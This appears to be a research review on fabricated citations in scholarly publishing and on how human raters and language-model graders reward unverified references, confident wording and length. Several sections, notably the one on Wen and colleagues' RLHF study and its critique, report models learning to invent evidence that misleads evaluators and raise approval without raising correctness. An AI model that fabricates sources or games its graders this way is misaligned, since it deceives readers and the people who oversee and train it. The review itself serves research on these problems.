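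*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a *Nature* investigation, also suggests that the Lancet count is low. The company Grounded AI ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 for the investigation by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100 by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that apparently doesn't exist. That is at least 1.6% of the whole sample, since they didn't check the rest, compared with 0.2% of papers in the Lancet audit for the same year. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 would be affected, though the sample covered only five large publishers.

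### Three audits of computing conferences

Xu and colleagues, who tested 13 models on computer science, also audited 56,381 papers published at eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. After checking every flagged reference by hand, they found at least one invalid reference in each of 604 papers (1.07%). They could not trace 603 of the invalid references, which appeared in 486 papers (0.86%). The other 136 pointed to real works but gave a substantially wrong title or other wrong details.

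Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference. In 2025 the share rose to 1.61% (about 235 of 14,607 papers), 81% above the earlier average.

The rise was steeper at conferences on language processing. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences of 2024 and 2025. They looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in the field, because these are easy to verify. Software flagged 2,950 papers that cited a title it couldn't match. They checked those papers by hand and found at least one false reference in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025, the latest conference, accounted for 154, of which 105 were in its main programme or companion volume rather than in workshops.

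Only one in ten flagged papers therefore had a false reference. The share rose with the number of flags, from 5% of papers with one flag to 77% of those with four or more, because parsing errors seldom occur repeatedly in the same list. Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference as false if a similar paper existed but at least two key details matched no reliable source, so their total includes some misdescribed references.

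*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compares references in papers from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021, before ChatGPT, and in 2025. It found 38 references with untraceable or reworded titles in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers, and none in 2021. Most of the listed authors were wrong in 46 references from 2025 and in none from 2021.

| Audit | Share of papers affected, earlier | Share of papers affected, 2025 |
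|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, AI and security | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues, language processing | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% |
| Bienz and colleagues, high-performance computing | 0% (2021) | 3.7% |

The definitions differ too much to conclude that high-performance computing has the worst problem. The rises within each study are better evidence, because each team used the same method for both periods.

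### Did language models produce them?

Untraceable references predate chatbots. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper that cites a 2021 conference talk, "Heimdallr", which does not appear in the conference's proceedings. The 2020–2024 rate would account for more than half of the affected papers in their 2025 sample. They suspect that some untraceable references are to internal or restricted documents.

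Authors can also pick up a false reference without using a model. Google Scholar includes entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. An author who copies one may trust it because it is in Google Scholar. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue that a false reference alone should not lead to an immediate penalty.

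Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of low-quality or fraudulent papers, are another source of false references. Topaz's team found the same two core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. The team named paper mills and changes in which journals the library indexes as possible contributors to the rise. Paper mills may also use language models, so those two explanations overlap.

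Timing doesn't settle the question either. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the steepest rise in the 111-million-reference audit began in mid-2024. Topaz's team points to the months between submission and publication. That can't be the whole explanation, because arXiv preprints don't have that delay and show the same late rise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants caused it, while Xu and colleagues suggest agents that write whole sections of a paper. Neither team tested its suggestion. Researchers may simply have taken a year or two to start asking chatbots for references.

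Auditors can't tell which model an author used or whether it had a search tool, and authors seldom say. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to disclose AI use, yet none disclosed using it for references. In one paper, a web address ended in a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links, but the authors had acknowledged only help with grammar.

Authors occasionally explain how a false reference got into their paper. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac noticed that a dental paper credited him with a *Nature* article he had never written. Its title resembled that of one of his preprints. One of the dental paper's co-authors told Naddaf and Quill that the reference was a corrupted suggestion from a language model, added by accident during drafting. The journal corrected the paper.

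Language models are the most likely main cause of the rise, given this evidence and the link between AI-assisted writing and unmatched references. The evidence does not show that any particular model was responsible, or whether models with search produce fewer or more false references in practice.

### Why published rates are far below laboratory rates

In experiments, models have often invented between a fifth and nine tenths of the references they were asked for. In published papers the estimated share is usually well under 1%. The two figures measure different things, and a simple product connects them:

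published rate = share of references a model supplied × its fabrication rate × share of fabrications nobody removed

Most references in a paper come from the authors' reading, their reference managers and earlier papers, not from a model. If models invent 20% of the references they supply and authors catch half of those, models would need to supply only 3.9% of all references to produce arXiv's rate of 0.39%. If models invent 50% and authors catch 90%, they would need to supply 7.8%. Nobody has measured in practice how many references models supply, how many of those are invented or how many inventions authors catch, so a low published rate doesn't show that models have become reliable or that authors check carefully.

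Models may invent fewer references in ordinary use than in experiments, many of which forbid search or require a fixed number of references. Most audits check mainly for titles that don't exist, so they miss wrong details and references that don't support the claims they're cited for.

### Where checking fails

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses, in which 39 people (41.5%) said they copied reference entries in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographies, without checking them. Nearly three quarters usually get their entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. Copying unchecked entries better explains how errors in real references spread than where invented references come from, since the button normally gives entries for works that exist. The greater worry for fabrication is that 13 of 75 AI users (17%) cite papers a model suggested without reading them.

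Peer review is a weak safeguard against false references. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 23 (76.7%) did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fabricated one. With so few reviewers, the true share who don't check thoroughly could be from about 59% to 88%. The team recruited through social media and emails to authors and committee members in AI and security, so the results may not hold in other fields. People also tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the 86.7% who said elsewhere in this one that they verify references may be too high a figure.

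In the 111-million-reference audit, Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the suspect references remained in the published versions. Some of these may be real works missing from the indexes, which journals would be right to keep. The figure also excludes papers that journals rejected. Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. This suggests that publishers stop many of them, perhaps often by rejecting the whole paper.

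Authors can send such a paper elsewhere if a journal rejects it. Better journals also offer only limited protection. In PubMed Central, fabrication rates were lowest in the top tenth of journals by impact and highest in the bottom tenth, but showed no clear trend in between.

### Rules at journals, conferences and arXiv

Publishers differ in how they treat a fabricated reference. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions that contain one. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the paper, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political science journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references and bars their authors from resubmitting the work. After publication, the usual remedies are correction and retraction. Tay reports that Springer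 Nature retracted a book on machine learning after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references.

People still need to check the results of automatic screening. The company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and sent 9,000 for manual checking. About 1,000 manuscripts had flagged references. The organisers rejected those with confirmed fabrications but didn't disclose how many. They also reported a significant false-positive rate, according to *HALLMARK* (2026), a comparison of reference checkers.

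In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as fabricated references. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained the policy on the social network X. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". arXiv finds such papers through a detection program and reader complaints. Suspended authors can ask to return after a year, but many must first submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times. Co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to be listed.

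Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who were not systematically checking reference lists. Research-integrity experts welcomed the suspension but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The high threshold protects authors who copied a bad entry from Google Scholar, but a single plausible false reference may not be enough to suspend anyone, and most affected papers have only one or two.

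### A consulting firm's report

Reports published outside academia are usually not peer reviewed, and no index covers most of the sources they cite. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, which sells a tool for detecting false references, checked the KPMG report's 45 citations. Five were accurate, 28 were to real sources but had reworded titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

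The larger problem was that the report misrepresented its sources. Most of them existed, but GPTZero found that 14 of the 33 it could identify did not support the claims attached to them. The report cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company as evidence that the company used AI agents, but the press release doesn't mention AI. Several citations were to material from the summer of 2025, only months before publication, so if a model found that material, it almost certainly had access to search.

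KPMG withdrew the report after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations objected to its claims about them, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which system the firm used or how much of the report it wrote. The errors came to light partly because the organisations could recognise false statements about themselves.

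## Human graders: what people reward in an answer

People who score chatbot answers seldom know the subject as well as the organisations in the KPMG report knew their own business, and many spend only about a minute on each answer. Developers still use these scores to rank and train models. If raters reward references they haven't checked and mark down "I'm not sure", a model can raise its score by inventing references.

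### References that raters don't check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) describe a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person was randomly assigned to see answers with no citations, one or five, shown as numerals. For some people the numerals led to relevant web pages, and for others to pages found for somebody else's questions. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance.

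Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), although 42% of participants checked at least once. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they already doubted it.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, though by 0.27 points less than relevant ones. But the two kinds looked identical unless someone checked them, and such checks were rare. For checking to explain an average gap of 0.27, each checked answer with random links would have had to lose almost three points. Those answers averaged 7.55, only about half a point below cited answers in general, and people who had found a random link did not trust later answers less. Most of the gap is probably a chance difference between the groups. The analysis makes that difference look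 too reliable by treating ten ratings from one person as independent. It is safer to conclude that a citation number adds about 0.4 points of trust whether or not the source is relevant.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied votes instead of trust ratings. On a public website, users asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models, nearly always with web search, and voted for the better one. The team collected 12,652 votes in spring 2025 and analysed them with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise votes into scores:

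probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

z = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (difference between the answers in some feature)

The weight β measures how strongly a feature, such as length, is associated with winning. The last column below converts β into an answer's chance of winning if it is one unit ahead on that feature, on the study's normalised scale, and the models are otherwise equal.

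| Feature | β | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims to which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.273 | 57% |

Voters thus favored answers with references that neither supported nor contradicted the claim almost as much as answers with supporting references. References that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These results come from about 800 conversations, in which a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim. They are correlations, so models that cite more may win because their answers are better in other ways. Voters clearly responded to more than the number of citations, since reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning and generally did better.

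A fabricated reference is harder to check than a link because the rater has to search for the title. Xu and colleagues found in their survey that even peer reviewers seldom check references thoroughly.

People use evidence about sources when they see it. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked participants to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. Participants picked the better answer significantly more often when they saw an explanation of where the information came from, how well sources supported it or how much of the topic it covered. But clarity, practical usefulness and their existing beliefs also influenced their choices.

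### Longer explanations

Length had the largest weight in the table, although it mattered less than half as much when users wanted a simple fact. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested the effect of length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with explanations of different lengths, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Another 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations.

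People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The team measured this ability as the chance that a person rates a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. The chance was 54% with long explanations, 57% with none, and about 60% with the models' ordinary explanations. It was 75% to 78% when the models' own probabilities for their answers replaced people's ratings. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

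### What "I'm not sure" does to a reader

In the same experiments, people gave the lowest confidence ratings to answers that began "I am not sure", higher ratings to those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's own probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But nobody used a system that matched its wording in this way, and the participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. They had little specialised knowledge to draw on. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

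People take an answer with no hedge as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answers to questions about obscure capital cities, and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's" and nearly 90% of those that began "The answer is", but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. Unless asked, the models tested in the study said how certain they were in only about 5% of their answers, so users at the time would have taken most of the models' wrong answers as confident.

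Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds and found out after each one whether they had been right to rely on the AI. When the AI's hedges were accurate, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Players who met five confident errors in the first 20 rounds made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again, compared with 98% for players who had met five needless hedges instead. The groups were small, and the team had removed the worst-performing fifth of participants, but the result suggests that false confidence does more lasting harm than excessive caution.

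Participants in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) could look things up, which makes the experiment closer to research use. In September 2023, 404 online workers each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. For two groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

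| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, "I'm not sure, but…" | AI, "It's not clear, but…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The phrase "I'm not sure" made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. A developer who went by satisfaction scores would remove the phrase that helped users most. The impersonal hedge did not make people less willing to use the system, but it improved accuracy less, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Neither hedge significantly changed how competent or honest people thought the system was, which is some evidence that admitting uncertainty need not harm a system's reputation.

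The hedges in this experiment contained no information, because Kim and colleagues placed them at random. They may have worked by making people more careful in general. In the "I'm not sure" group, accuracy was almost the same on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%), and both were well above the 63.9% accuracy of people who saw no hedges.

Two experiments from 2026 show that the benefit of hedging depends on where the hedges go and what form they take. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people working with an AI partner accepted 59% of its wrong contributions when it did not hedge. When the experimenters hedged only the wrong contributions, acceptance of these fell to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. But when the AI's own measure of uncertainty determined the hedges, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct contributions.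 Acceptance then fell by about as much for correct contributions as for wrong ones, and neither fall was statistically significant.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that uncertainty marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more, and that marks on the relations an answer asserts made people click fewer links and search the web less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people searched more often after an "I'm not sure" answer (34% of the time) than after one without a hedge (23%). Readers may treat detailed marks as a sign that somebody has already checked the answer.

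### How ratings enter training

Developers can't ask people to score every answer a model gives during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect a limited number of ratings and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process can reward wrong answers, either because raters approve of them or because the reward model predicts the ratings incorrectly.

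Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against hedging in four datasets used to train one public reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They also preferred plain text to emphatic text.

The reward model's preference seems much stronger. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If it uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward models usually do, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means it predicts a more than 99% chance that raters will choose the plain one. Capital cities may be an extreme case, since few people want a hedged answer about them, but the scores show how training could turn a mild preference into a strong one.

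The raters may also have had a good reason to reject hedged texts. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of nine models, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. The preference data don't show whether raters disliked the hedging itself or the wrong answers. Telling the two apart would require comparing hedged and plain versions of the same answer.

### Did training teach models to mislead raters?

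Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and articles, and to write short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the text available, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted its answers much more often afterwards.

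The models invented evidence before training too, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training it was more persuasive. One answer about open-access publishing contained made-up quotations with figures for the economic benefits, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they hadn't become careless.

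Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reported serious faults in the training in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software had cut each text to about a tenth of its usual length, so 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model saw none of the text. When they re-ran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. When they supplied the full texts, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part of the study that involved people.

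This greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But the faulty setup partly resembles answering specialised questions from memory, where the model may not know the answer and the rater may not have the paper. Training can't reward correct answers if neither the model nor the rater can recognise them. However, when Fluri and colleagues reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so missing information alone did not reproduce the original result.

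The findings about the raters are more robust because the raters had the whole text. Even if the training was odd, it produced wrong answers that they accepted more often.

### Time, expertise and agreement

Being able to check an answer did not protect people from accepting wrong ones:

| Raters and task | What they could use | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, medical questions (Kim and colleagues) | Links and the web | 67% |
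| The same task, answers beginning "I'm not sure" | Links and the web | 48% |
| Experienced readers, before the model's training (Wen and colleagues) | The text, for 3 minutes | 41% to 47% |
| The same task, after training | The text, for 3 minutes | 65% to 70% |
| Programming students, before training | Running the program, for 10 minutes | 30% |
| The same task, after training | Running the program, for 10 minutes | 48% |

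The tasks are too different to show which raters were best, but the medical experiment shows why access to the web isn't enough. Of the people without an AI, 93% said they had based their answers on an internet search, compared with 19% of those who saw the AI's unhedged answers. On the four questions the AI got wrong, the people without it were right 65% of the time, while those who saw its unhedged answers were right 33% of the time. People reported reading the linked sources for about two thirds of the answers but clicked a link for only about one third, though some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources.

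Specialists can spot an invented finding more easily than lay raters when it contradicts something they know. A neurologist could reject ChatGPT's invented trial of clomipramine for migraine at once, while a lay rater would have to look the drug up. But a specialist may accept an invented result that fits what the field expects. None of the experiments in the table used specialists, so the table doesn't show how much expertise helps.

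Agreement between raters doesn't prove that they are right, as Wen and colleagues' programming task shows. Two evaluators' judgements correlated at 0.63 with each other, but only at 0.49 with actual correctness. If their mistakes had been independent, their judgements would have correlated with each other at only about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They must have made many of the same mistakes, probably because they relied on similar simple tests, with an average of 2.4 per program. Adding more raters of the same kind would not remove these shared mistakes.

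Three expert annotators reviewed 100 of the *Search Arena* comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because only the user knew what the question was for. The 68% measures agreement between experts and users, not among experts. Measuring how far specialists agree on answers in their own field would require several of them to score the same answers independently. Researchers would also have to record whether each specialist had opened the cited papers, since two who trusted the same invented reference would agree even though neither had checked it.

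## Language models as graders: what they reward and what they can check

Having specialists open every cited paper is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a language model score the answers. The errors the model can detect depend first on the material it is given, and three set-ups are common.

| Set-up | What the grader sees | Can it detect an invented finding? | Can it detect a fabricated reference? |
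|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a known answer | The question, the known answer and the model's answer | Yes, if the finding contradicts the known answer | No, unless the known answer names the right source |
| Choice between two answers | The question and both answers | Only if it knows the subject | Only if it knows the literature or the reference looks odd |
| Scoring against a rubric | The question, the answer and the criteria | Yes, if a criterion states the right result | It can see that a reference is there, but not that the work exists |

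In the first set-up, the grader compares a model's answer with a correct answer settled in advance. AA-Omniscience uses this method and labels each answer correct, partly correct, wrong or unattempted. The grader needs little knowledge of the subject but still has to use judgement. For example, one question in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a test of graders, is when people began to associate jelly beans with Easter. The known answer is the 1930s, but human annotators also accepted "the early 20th century". The grader checks only what the known answer contains, so a model that gives the right decade but also cites a non-existent paper still gets full marks.

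Arena-Hard-Auto is a popular benchmark of the second kind. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes its procedure. The grader first writes its own answer to the question, then compares the two competing answers with it and gives one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one side to a clear win for the other. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, because graders often favour whichever answer comes first. Nobody has established the right answer, so the grader relies on its own, which it produces from memory, like the answers it is judging.

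In the third set-up, the grader checks an answer against each criterion in a written list. A criterion may state a fact that the answer should contain, so the grader can tell if the answer gets that fact wrong. Or it may describe a quality, such as citing relevant studies, which the grader has to judge from the text alone.

### Correct answers that express doubt

Wording can sway even a grader that has been given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* used 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot that people had already marked right or wrong, and added a phrase expressing either confidence or doubt to each answer without changing its content. The results below are for GPT-4's 1,000 answers, of which 844 were right. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

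| Grader | Wording | Right answers marked right | Wrong answers marked right | GPT-4's resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 95.0% | 53.2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | Doubtful | 47.8% | 12.8% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain | 94.8% | 32.1% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | Doubtful | 91.8% | 23.8% | 81% |

GPT-4's true score was 84%. Hedging every answer would have cost it 46 points with the smaller grader and four with the larger one. (The human labels aren't perfect either. One printed example counts as wrong although it gives the known answer, a television character called Rick.)

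In one study, most of the five language models tested as graders were biased against answers that expressed doubt, though larger models were less sensitive to it. Adding expressions of doubt to a stronger model's answers made the graders switch more than 30% of their preferences to a weaker model. Human graders judged the answers by correctness instead.

### Fake citations and changed verdicts

A grader may also respond to signs of authority. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave six graders 150 pairs of answers and then added an invented source to one answer in each pair. The source was a web address, a quotation from a famous person or a book. It didn't change the answer's content, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Because graders don't always repeat their own verdicts, the team also measured how often they did so on unchanged pairs.

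| Grader | Same verdict, nothing added | Same verdict, fake web address | Same verdict, fake quotation | Same verdict, fake book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.6% | 70.0% | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 85.5% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.3% | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 86.6% | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 88.4% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 80.5% | 74.5% | 78.5% |

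GPT-3.5 changed about a third of its verdicts when a fake source was added to one answer, compared with 9% when it judged the same answers again unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo changed hardly any more verdicts with the fake source than without it. The test used only 150 pairs of answers, so a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

The measure counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show how often the fake source helped the answer that included it. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which the grader's stated reason for preferring an answer was that it had citations, but they don't report how common this was. The pairs also came from collections of human preferences, in which the two answers are often close in quality. A fake source would probably change fewer verdicts if one answer were clearly better.

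### References that lowered the score

Feuer and colleagues got the opposite result when they tried to raise scores on Arena-Hard-Auto by adding references, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Putting a list of real, verified references on the general subject at the end of each answer cut the score by 49%. Spreading five to seven references through each answer, chosen to suit GPT-4's answer to the same question, cut it by 48%.

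The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

- Ye and colleagues added a single source written to fit the answer, while Feuer and colleagues added several that didn't always fit.
- Arena-Hard-Auto tells the grader to value relevance and concision, and GPT-4o mini often called the added references unnecessary. Many of the requests were practical ones, such as how to build a chatbot, that don't call for a bibliography.
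- Feuer and colleagues measured whether the answer did better or worse. Ye and colleagues measured whether the verdict changed at all, so a grader that turned against the answer with the fake source would also have counted as affected.

The results are therefore compatible, since one fitting source can decide a close comparison while many can look like padding. The references in the first test were real, so GPT-4o mini wasn't penalising fabrication. A model trained on its scores would learn to leave out real sources as well as invented ones.

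The same graders were lenient about false statements. When Feuer and colleagues made one important fact in each answer wrong, the score fell by only 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and shortening them lowered it by 63%, even though concision was one of the criteria. Such a grader would probably take little off a fluent answer's score for an invented finding.

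### Newer graders

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. For each of 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it paired a plain correct answer with a wrong one that had invented citations and scholarly jargon. In a separate test, also built from TruthfulQA, the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant. The table shows how often each grader picked the correct answer.

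| Grader | Wrong answer has fake citations | The same, with a warning | The same, after reviewing its own verdict | Wrong answer sounds certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% |

Gemma did no better than chance on pairs with fake citations. Yin and colleagues don't give a score for the same pairs without the citations, so some of the mistakes may come from ignorance. The last column suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause, since the same graders did far better on questions from the same benchmark when the wrong answer merely sounded confident. It also suggests that the bias against answers that express doubt has weakened since 2024.

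Warning the grader about the bias beforehand helped most. Without a warning, Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong. The warning corrected 62 of these, though the resulting score of 90.6% implies three new mistakes. Asking Opus 4.6 to review its own verdict corrected only 28. When the review failed, Opus 4.6 typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

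The warning may have raised scores partly by making graders mark down any answer with citations. The answer with citations was wrong in every pair, so a grader that always chose the answer without citations would have scored 100%. Testing this explanation would require pairs in which the correct answer cites a real paper.

An answer's stated author also affects how graders judge it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that they favour answers labelled as an expert's most, then another person's, then a model's. For GPT-4o, swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers moved its choices by 18 percentage points. The graders almost never mentioned the label in their explanations, so reading those will rarely reveal this bias.

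### Why a grader without search misses the same inventions

TruthfulQA suits model graders because their training text probably includes corrections of the popular myths it asks about. Specialised findings are harder to grade, because a paper too obscure for one model to learn was probably rare in the grader's training text too. The grader then can't distinguish an obscure title from an invented one, so it risks accepting fabrications or penalising models for citing real but little-known work. A stronger grader helps only if it has learned more of the relevant literature.

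*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 as a grader without internet access, and it accepted an invented citation. Mistral 7B had written that the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Golden State Warriors play only in California. The newspaper published no such article, and the claim is false anyway, because the team also plays away games. GPT-4.1 passed the answer on the grounds that the team's home games are in California. It did reject a citation that was wholly implausible.

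Mao and colleagues told their grader, GPT-4.1, to judge only the claim when it couldn't verify a citation. This is sensible for a grader that can't look anything up, but it won't mark down a false source attached to a plausible claim. Training a model on such verdicts therefore doesn't penalize it for inventing sources, as long as they look plausible.

### How well models verify references

*CiteAudit* tests graders on references directly. Its first set has 3,586 real references and 2,500 false ones. The team made the false ones by changing the title in 1,000 real references, the authors in another 1,000, and the venue, year or identifier in 500. The second set has 2,889 correct and 467 false references, which the team collected from manuscripts and scholarly records. Most of the false references in the first set misdescribe a real work rather than invent one, so the test partly measures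 whether graders check exact details.

The team compared several models and GPTZero's commercial checker with its own system, which searches a record of references it has already verified, then the web, and finally scholarly databases. A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, decides whether the results match the reference. It may use only those results, and it must reject a title with even one added or missing word. It also can't count another paper's reference list as proof that a work exists, which guards against false references that authors have copied from each other.

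The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Grader | False references caught, altered set | Real references rejected, altered set | False references caught, collected set | Real references rejected, collected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
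| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| System with lookup | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught nearly every false reference in the first set because it rejected nearly everything, including 94% of the real ones. GPT-5.2 rejected none of the real references in the first set, which were clean, but almost half of those in the second, perhaps because references in manuscripts are untidily formatted.

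The lookup system did much better on the collected set than any model, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lookup, because the system also used different instructions and a different model, and some of the other models may have searched too. When the team tried the models' chat interfaces and told the models to search, they didn't search reliably, and the team couldn't trace where the models' evidence came from.

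Some of the figures are also oddly regular. Gemini 3 Pro, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen3 each rejected the same share of real references in both sets to within 0.04 percentage points, although chance alone should produce differences of around one point. Someone should repeat the test before anyone relies on the precise rates.

Even the lookup system would give many false alarms where false references are rare. In a list of 1,000 references of which ten are false, it would catch nine or ten and wrongly reject about 51 real ones, so only about one rejection in six would be right. As a shortcut, it also accepts a reference that is similar enough to one it has already verified, so a copy with one wrong detail might pass.

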